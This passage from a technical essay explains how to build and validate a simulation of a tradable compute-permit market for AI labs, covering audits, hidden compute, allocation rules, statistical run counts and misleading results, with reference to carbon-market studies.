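where excess emissions are those above the firms' credits and c sets how heavily they count. Wang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three standard ways of dividing credits: by past emissions, by emissions per unit of output and by firm size. They also tried three schedules for the yearly total. In the runs they describe most closely, the learned policy led to more production and higher emissions than the fixed rules, but fewer excess emissions. That isn't surprising, because total emissions don't appear in the formula. A compute regulator that scored designs only on hidden compute would make a similar mistake, and would prefer a price ceiling of $10 million, under which the labs hide nothing and use 210 units.

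### The labs and the order of events

Each simulated lab needs four properties:

- **Value of compute.** In the three-lab market, q units are worth aq − q²/2, with a equal to 100 for A, 80 for B and 60 for C.
- **Cash.** This is the most a lab can spend on permits and fines in a year.
- **Patience.** The program stores today's value of a dollar next year, such as 90 cents.
- **Market share at risk.** A lab loses θ million dollars of business for each unit of compute its rivals use.

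The last property can stop trades. If only C has a θ of 7.5 and it holds 37.5 free permits, it won't sell any at a price of 30, because the first sale would gain it only $7.5 million. But if all three labs have the same θ and take the price as given, each bids θ more for every permit, so the price rises to 37.5 and nobody's compute changes. This property therefore affects who trains only if the labs differ in how much they fear their rivals.

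A year in the program then runs as follows:

```
for each year:
    supply = cap for the year, adjusted for any price limits
    free permits = allocation rule(cap, baselines)
    price = bisect(permits wanted at each price, supply)
    for each lab:
        trade permits; choose compute used, report and savings
    for each lab:
        measured = used * exp(random error)
        audit if measured > trigger * report,
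            or if the lottery picks the lab
        if the audit proves hidden compute: charge the fine
        cancel permits equal to the report; carry over savings
    update baselines and audit records
    store the outcome measures
```

The program loops over the labs twice so that every lab commits to its report before the random draws. If a lab could see its measurement first, it would write its report to stay just under the trigger. Some real labs might be able to do this because they run their own meters, and a designer can test that case by swapping the order of the loops.

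Bisection finds the clearing price by repeatedly halving a range:

```
bisect(wanted, supply):
    low = 0; high = 200
    repeat 20 times:
        middle = (low + high) / 2
        if wanted(middle) > supply: low = middle
        else: high = middle
    return middle
```

With weak enforcement and 150 permits on sale, the labs want no permits at a price of $100 million, 10 at $50 million and 120 at $25 million, so the program keeps lowering the price. At $12.5 million they want 195, more than are on sale, so the program raises the price again. After halving the search range 20 times, it finds a price within $200 of the true price of $20 million.

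Bisection works only if the labs want fewer permits as the price rises, which some audit rules don't guarantee. Printing demand at every price from 0 to 200 takes a moment and reveals the problem. Demand can also jump. With a flat fine of $100 million and a detection probability of 0.1, the labs want 210 permits just below a price of 10 and none just above it. Bisection finds the right price, but neither quantity equals the 150 on sale. The program must then hand out all 150 and record the other 60 units as hidden. (If it simply used the demand at the final price, it could report a market with no permits or no cheating, depending on a rounding error.)

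### How the labs decide

The simplest method is to calculate each lab's best response. A lab that takes the price as given follows the rules derived for fines. For a dominant lab, the program tries many bids, finds the clearing price for each and keeps the most profitable bid. If several labs are large enough to move the price, the program updates their bids in turn until none wants to change its bid. The bids can cycle without settling, or settle at different values depending on which lab moves first, so the program should try several starting points.

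When a simulation calculates the labs' choices, it uses the exact odds of a fine and only the tactics the programmer listed. Simulated labs will never log training as serving, for example, unless the programmer included that tactic.

Learning labs can discover such tactics. They begin with roughly random choices and repeat what is profitable. The firms and government that Wang and colleagues simulated needed 400 million training samples before their behaviour stabilised. Real labs would not get millions of years of practice, although they could run their own simulations. Rare fines are also hard to learn from. At an annual detection probability of 0.1, a lab that cheats for 20 years has a 12% chance of never being caught. At 0.01, a lab would have to cheat for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of being fined at least once. A lab with too little training may therefore cheat because it has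 never been fined, and the result looks the same as if the fine were too low.

It seems best to start with calculated labs, because someone can check them by hand, and use learning labs later to search for loopholes. In between, the program can let calculated labs make mistakes. A lab then chooses option j with probability

P(j) = e^(λπ_j) / Σ e^(λπ_k)

where π_j is the expected profit from option j, the sum runs over all the options, and λ sets how reliably the lab picks the best one. With two options, it picks the worse one a sixth of the time when λ times the difference in profit is about 1.6. That matches the students in Cason and Gangadharan's audit experiment who broke the rules even when complying was clearly better.

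Other experiments also suggest that labs should not be modelled as perfect calculators when enforcement is weak. Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2008), in *Imperfect Enforcement of Emissions Trading and Industry Welfare*, found that participants committed fewer violations than theory predicted in cases where it predicted many. The theory also treats some policies as equivalent that may not be. In the three-lab market, predicted use is 150 units with either 150 permits and a detection probability of 0.3 or 90 permits and a probability of 0.1. The experiments of Caffera and Chavez (2016), in *The Regulatory Choice of Noncompliance in the Lab*, suggest that behaviour may differ significantly from the theory when a policy that induces compliance is compared with one that tolerates cheating.

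### Adding parts one at a time

The first version of the program should have honest labs, no measurement error and a single year. The designer then adds one part at a time, moving on only when the program's result matches an answer worked out by hand. If every part is switched on from the start, the program can contain two errors that partly cancel, and there will be no known answer to check the result against.

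| What the program contains | What it must return |
|---|---|
| Honest labs that take the price as given | Price 30, total use 150 |
| Detection probability 0.1, marginal fine 100 + 10v | Price 20, total use 180 |
| Honest labs, with A bidding strategically and no resale | A buys 52.5 permits at 21.25 |
| Measurement error of 0.3 and a trigger of 1.5, honest labs | Audits of 8.8% of labs |
| Saving between a cap of 150 and a cap of 50 | Prices 44.2 and 49.1, about 43 permits saved |
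| Half a free permit next year for each reported unit | Price 54.5, total use 150 |

The fourth test involves chance, so the program won't return exactly 8.8%. With 10,000 simulated labs, anything from 8.3% to 9.4% is fine. The other five should match to several decimal places.

The simulation needs separate tests for bookkeeping errors. In every year, the permits the regulator has issued must equal those it cancelled plus those that labs saved or let expire. Every dollar a lab pays must reach another lab or the public. Listing the labs in a different order shouldn't change the results, but it will if the first lab in the list gets to buy before the others.

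Raising the measurement error also tests whether the simulated regulator is using each lab's true compute, which the program stores and can easily expose to the regulator by accident. If audits catch the same labs when the error rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the regulator probably has access to the true values. Wang and colleagues gave the government in their simulation this kind of access deliberately. It could observe every firm's private attributes and excess emissions, so the firms had no way to lie, and the results therefore don't cover false reports.

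These tests matter even more when an AI system writes the code. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to check algebra and write the simulation code, then checked all the output. Passing the tests shows that the program solves the intended equations, but not that those equations describe real labs.

### Laying out the comparison

The designer mainly compares three allocation rules: a full auction, full grandfathering, and a hybrid that gives out half the permits for free. The designer runs each rule under every combination of the other settings to see whether the best rule depends on them.

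| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Allocation | Auction, grandfathering, hybrid |
| Measurement error | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 |
| Detection probability for the first hidden unit | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Price collar | None, 25 to 35 |
| Banking | None, discounted saving |

This gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Varying one setting at a time would require far fewer, but it would miss effects that appear only when several settings change together.

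*EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) found such an effect in a simulation of a simplified Italian power system from 2025 to 2040, in which power companies and a policymaker learn. It tested an Italian proposal to compensate gas plants for their carbon costs, so that these costs no longer raise the wholesale price of electricity, and to recover the money through consumers' bills. The policy raised emissions over the whole period by 57% when there were payments for backup capacity but no special support for clean energy, and by 8% under the most generous support for renewables and storage. The cost savings were similar, at 12% and 11%. Testing the policy under only one level of support would therefore have led to badly misjudging its effect on emissions under other levels.

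Measurement error and detection need some care, because they are not independent settings. If the program simply fixes the detection probability at 0.1, changing the measurement error has no effect on what labs do. The designer can separate them in three steps:

1. For each level of error, set the trigger so that 9% of honest labs set it off. The triggers are about 1.14, 1.5 and 2.6.
2. Add enough random audits to bring an honest lab's chance of an audit to 30%.
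3. Let an audit prove a violation one time in six, one in three, two in three, or always. The detection probability for the first hidden unit is then 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

The measurement error now affects only how fast the chance of detection rises with the size of the violation. A lab that uses 1.25 times what it reports has an 85% chance of an audit when the error is 0.1, 44% when it is 0.3 and 35% when it is 0.7.

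A fourth rule is also worth adding, with fixed limits that labs can't trade. Popoyan and Sapio (2023), in *Prevention first vs. cap-and-trade policies in an agent-based integrated assessment model*, simulated both tradable emission permits and operating permits of the kind governments often use for other pollutants, and found that trading doesn't necessarily give better results for the climate or the economy. In the three-lab market, a fixed limit of 50 units for each honest lab loses $400 million of value a year compared with perfect trading. The market isn't worth running if a tradable scheme with underbidding, fees and hoarding loses more than that.

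#### Using the same luck for every rule

Each run includes random measurement errors, random audits and random changes in what compute is worth to the labs. If the auction is simulated in a year of weak demand and grandfathering in a year of strong demand, the difference in results will partly reflect demand rather than the allocation rules. The program should therefore use the same random draws for every rule.

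For a fair comparison of the two allocation rules, the simulation has to label each random draw by run, year, lab and purpose. If it takes the next number from a list instead, one extra audit under the auction shifts every later draw, and the two rules are no longer tested under the same conditions.

The number of runs needed to know an average within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

n = (1.96 × σ / m)²

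where σ is the standard deviation of the results between runs. Suppose a trial batch shows that total compute has a standard deviation of 12 units, and the designer wants the average to within 1 unit. That takes 554 runs, or about 80,000 for all 144 combinations.

Comparing two rules means estimating the difference between their average results, so the number of runs needed depends on how much that difference varies from run to run. With separate draws for each rule, its standard deviation is 12 × √2, or about 17, and each rule needs 1,107 runs. If both rules use the same draws and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 5.4 and 111 runs per rule are enough. The 0.9 is an assumption and should be replaced with the correlation measured in the trial batch.

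Estimating fine revenue takes more runs because fines are large and infrequent. In the weak enforcement case, each lab pays $1.5 billion a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Estimating the average total for three labs to within $10 million takes more than 23,000 runs. The designer can skip the simulation here, since the expected fine for each violation is easy to calculate.

With this many runs, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so it helps to report effect sizes too, as Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues do. They found that both the rise in emissions and the fall in costs were significant, but the effect on costs was much smaller and shrank over time.

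### Choosing the numbers and testing them

Some inputs can come from data. A trial period of measurement could show how much estimates of the same training run disagree, and test cases with known hidden compute could show how often audits prove that compute was hidden. The value of compute to a lab is much harder to find out, because nobody outside the lab sees its plans and the lab has reasons to exaggerate.

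Unfortunately, this is also the input that matters most in the three-lab market. The table shows the results, again solved by hand, of raising one input at a time by 10% from the weak enforcement case.

| Input raised by 10% | Permit price ($m) | Hidden compute | Change in hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | |
| Value of compute (a) for every lab | 24 | 42 | +40% |
| Cap | 17.5 | 22.5 | −25% |
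| Detection probability | 21 | 27.1 | −10% |
| Fine on the first hidden unit | 20.5 | 28.5 | −5% |

A modest error in the estimated value of compute would therefore outweigh the accuracy gained by estimating the detection probability carefully. The designer should run the whole comparison under several quite different assumptions about value, including a large jump like one a new product might cause. The first real auctions would help narrow the range, though underbidding and cheating both make compute look less valuable than it is.

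The simulated labs' honesty also needs calibrating. A designer could start by giving the labs the settings from Murphy and Stranlund's first laboratory experiment and lowering λ until they comply as often as the students in it did (27% of the time). Real markets are harder to match. Calel and colleagues found a weak link between fines and compliance in the EU carbon market, which a simulation can't reproduce if its labs consider only the expected fine. The designer should therefore try adding labs that comply out of habit or fear for their reputation.

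After the tests, readers need to know which assumptions would change the recommendation. Gan identifies such assumptions for a different question, whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from research on more capable models. The answer depends on how much of the lab's compute can serve customers once that research has finished. In the baseline, customers are the cheaper source if the share is above 63.5%. If the regulator lets customers give up three times as much service, the threshold rises above 100%, so research on capabilities is always the cheaper source. Changing the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% doesn't move the threshold. People who disagree about that chance could therefore still agree on where the compute should come from, if they accept the rest of the model.

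A compute permit simulation could report its results the same way, for instance by giving the trading fee or the size of lab A at which grandfathering stops being better than an auction.

### How the results can mislead

If a simulation assumes that all labs take the price as given, trade without fees and can borrow freely, its finding that allocation doesn't matter follows from those assumptions. You can recognize this when total compute, hidden compute and price are identical under all three rules and only the public's revenue differs. *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition* (2019) describes such assumptions as unrealistic even for carbon, where a few large participants often have significant market power and trading frictions make the initial allocation important.

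*Investment Incentives under Emission Trading* (Camacho-Cuena, Requate and Waichman, 2012) reports a laboratory market in which auctioning and grandfathering were equivalent, as frictionless theory predicted. But when participants received free permits, the trading method affected how efficiently the permits changed hands. A designer should therefore simulate the actual trading method and add fees, cash limits and a dominant lab separately, so that if the three rules then differ, it is clear which friction is responsible.

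A simulation overstates how well an audit trigger works if the labs in it can't respond to the trigger. Suppose every cheating lab is assumed to report half its compute. With a measurement error of 0.3, a trigger of 1.5 then appears to lead to audits of 83% of the cheating labs, but the figure drops to 27% if they learn to report four-fifths of their use. The designer can measure how much a result depends on this by running the simulation once with the labs' old behaviour and once after they have adjusted to the new rule. The simulated labs also need to be able to bias the measurements, for instance by logging training as serving.

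Short simulations can miss the most important effects. In the Italian study's market without special support for clean energy, removing the carbon price from gas plants' bids raised emissions by 7% in the early years but by 99% in the last ones. In *Carbon policies*, an older simulation study by Chappin, Dijkema and de Vries (2010), emissions from electricity kept rising for 10 to 15 years under both a carbon tax and permit trading because power plants last so long. Large cuts came only after 20 to 40 years, and only with a tight cap or a high enough tax. Chips wear out much sooner than power plants, so a compute simulation probably doesn't need to cover 40 years, but it should run long enough for baselines to update and saved permits to be used.

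The last simulated years are unreliable for another reason. Labs know that saved permits will be worthless once the simulation ends, so they stop saving, and the threat of closer audits next year no longer deters them. If the price falls or cheating jumps just before the end, the designer should run the simulation for a few more years and leave those extra years out of the results.

Averages can obscure the violations that a regulator fears most. The average is 3 units if the labs together hide 3 units in every simulation run, but also if one lab hides 150 units in one run out of 50 and nobody hides anything in the rest. The second case could mean a secret training run as large as the entire cap. The median and the 95th percentile are both zero, and the usual 95% range would also exclude it. The 99th percentile and the largest violation would both show it.

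Finding rare events also takes many more simulation runs than estimating an average. If a huge violation happens on average once in 200 runs, there is a 6% chance that 554 runs will contain none. Estimating its frequency to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 19,000 runs. It may be quicker to search for such violations directly, by giving one lab plenty of cash, a very valuable use for a single large model and a fine capped by law, then checking whether the lab would profit from hiding the whole training run.
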